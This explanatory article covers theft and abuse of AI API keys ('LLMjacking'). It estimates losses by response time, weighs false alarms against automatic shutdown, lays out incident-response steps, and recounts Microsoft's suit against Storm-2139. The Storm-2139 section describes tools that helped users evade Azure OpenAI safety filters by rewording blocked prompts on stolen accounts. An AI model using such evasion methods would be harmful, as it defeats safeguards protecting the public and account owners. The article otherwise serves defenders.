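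A leaked key that shows no activity may still be abused later. Heaton describes a Stony Brook University experiment that left working keys in 300 decoy software packages. A bot tested one Amazon key after 7.86 seconds, but the OpenAI keys went unused for weeks before someone spent the whole balance in under 24 hours. The researchers suspect that the keys changed hands in between. Thieves drained only AI keys with unrestricted permissions. This fits the argument for narrow permissions, although the thieves may have reached the unrestricted keys first.

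### What each hour of delay costs

Google's figure of $100,000 a day works out at about $4,170 an hour, or $69 a minute. If the thief spends at a steady rate, the loss depends only on how long the calls continue:

```
loss = charges per hour × hours until someone stops the calls
```

| Time until the calls stop | Loss |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $350 |
| 1 hour | $4,170 |
| 8 hours, overnight | $33,300 |
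| 24 hours | $100,000 |
| 63 hours, from Friday at 6 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. | $262,500 |

Some thefts run up charges faster. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the 500,000 calls produced the whole bill of nearly $1 million. If they did, each call cost about $2 and the victim lost $125,000 an hour. At the retailer's half a cent per answer, the same number of calls would cost $2,500. Limiting the key to a small model can therefore save more money than detecting the theft quickly, though a thief with the key can still send longer prompts than the proxy would allow. The Google figures quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* don't support its higher estimate of a possible six-digit loss in six minutes.

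Late usage data and slow human response both add to the delay. Suppose the data arrives ten minutes late and the engineer on call needs another 20 minutes to revoke the key. At Google's rate, the retailer loses about $2,100. If the same alert goes out at 3 a.m. and nobody reads it until 9 a.m., the loss is about $25,000. Having someone on call would save more than $20,000, compared with a few hundred dollars from paying for faster data.

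Many companies don't get even a late alert. Truffle Security found a budget alert on only 9.5% of the leaked keys it examined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that the developers whose Gemini bill reached $82,000 in 48 hours normally paid $180 a month. An alert set at $12 a day, twice their normal daily spending, would have gone off within half a minute if the usage data had been immediate.

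No person can react to the fastest attacks in time. In a CrowdStrike case from May 2026, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in an initial two-minute burst (Business Standard, 2026). Only an automatic limit, such as a hard spending cap, helps at that speed.

### What false alarms cost

The retailer could revoke the key automatically whenever an alarm goes off, but a false alarm would take the assistant away from shoppers. If each shopper asks three or four questions, the assistant serves about 17,000 people a day, or roughly 700 an hour. If one in ten of them contacts the staff instead, again at an assumed $5 each, an hour without the assistant costs about $350. A theft at Google's rate costs $4,170 an hour, about twelve times as much, so automatic shutdown is worthwhile if at least one alarm in twelve is real.

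Use of a decoy key or an unexplained excess in the provider's count probably meets that standard. Activity at 4 a.m. doesn't, so it should only prompt someone to investigate.

Rules about shoppers' accounts need more care because there are so many accounts. A rule that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the 17,000 daily shoppers produces 17 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, they would take more than four hours of staff time, and the staff would soon stop reading them. The retailer should flag an account only when it shows several signals at once, such as long prompts and many simultaneous conversations. It can then lower the account's daily limit while someone checks, which barely affects an honest shopper.

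Spending alerts also have to reach the security team. Sysdig argues that unexpected spending on models is a security matter as well as a financial one. An accountant who sees the assistant's bill double may assume that legitimate use has grown.

### What to do, in order

If the misuse comes through the proxy, the retailer should suspend the accounts responsible and leave the provider key alone. A stolen provider key needs a different response:

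1. **Disable the key.** The team should do this before it investigates, since every hour of investigation may cost thousands of dollars. Where the provider offers a way to disable a key without deleting it, the team can reverse a false alarm. It should also disable any keys, service accounts and sign-ins that the intruder created.
2. **Find every copy.** The team should search the secret store, build system, staging servers, code history, logs, backups and developers' laptops, and ask which outside companies hold the key.
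3. **Rotate.** Once the team knows how the key leaked, it should issue a replacement with narrow permissions, or move the proxy to workload identity. It should also replace any other secret that was stored in the same place.
4. **Review the logs.** The review should start from the first request that the proxy didn't send, which may be weeks before the bill rose.
5. **Dispute the charges.** The team should send the provider a timeline with the unfamiliar addresses, the models used and the time it disabled the key.

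The order of the second and third steps matters most. If the key leaked from the build system and the team puts a new one there at once, the thief gets the new one too. The assistant stays offline in the meantime, unless the team can run it from a clean server with a new key kept away from the suspected source of the leak.

Disabling the original key may not cut off the attacker. In the intrusion Brucato and Clark describe, the attacker made new access keys for four existing users and then created a new administrator account. Heaton reports that an attacker in one of Google's cases disguised a backdoor account as an internal billing tool. The team should therefore compare the full list of accounts and keys with its own records instead of looking for suspicious names.

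The provider's own precautions are not enough on their own. Amazon automatically quarantines keys it detects as leaked, but the quarantine still permits many damaging actions, as The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports. Of the 10,616 leaked key pairs that Truffle Security retested, 88% still worked.

Outside companies are easy to forget in the second step. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, including the hosting company Railway and the coding tool OpenCode. If a retailer had given its key to such a platform, the key could leak even if the retailer made no mistake on its own systems. The retailer should keep a list of every company that holds one of its keys, so that it can replace the affected keys the day a company on the list announces a breach.

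As well as reviewing the charges, the team needs to use the logs to find out whether the thief read uploaded files and whether any calls broke the provider's rules. If the key was used to attack other companies, the retailer should tell the provider before the provider asks.

The team shouldn't count on getting its money back. Unit 42 says that victims have very little recourse to recover the charges. According to TechSpot, the developers with the $82,000 bill deleted their exposed keys, disabled the Gemini API, turned on two-factor authentication and opened a support request, but reported no meaningful resolution. They argued that a jump from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days was obvious abuse and that the provider should have stopped it automatically. The argument is reasonable, since the provider could see the jump before they could, but it doesn't oblige the provider to pay.

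### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Providers can also take resellers to court, as Microsoft did with a group it calls Storm-2139. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI service to make prohibited images. That December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

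According to Microsoft, some members of the group built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the group's customers used them to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The keys came from credentials that Azure customers had exposed publicly.

A provider's safety filters still apply to requests made with a stolen key, but the group's software helped users get round them. The key let those users experiment on somebody else's account. When a filter blocked a request, the violation counted against the Azure customer, and the user could reword the prompt and try again.

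Microsoft said the seizure disrupted the group and led its members to blame one another. But it filed the suit about five months after discovering the misuse, so legal action is too slow to stop a theft in progress. The suit also depended on evidence from many customers' accounts, which only the provider could put together. A single victim like the retailer can help by keeping its logs and passing them to the provider.
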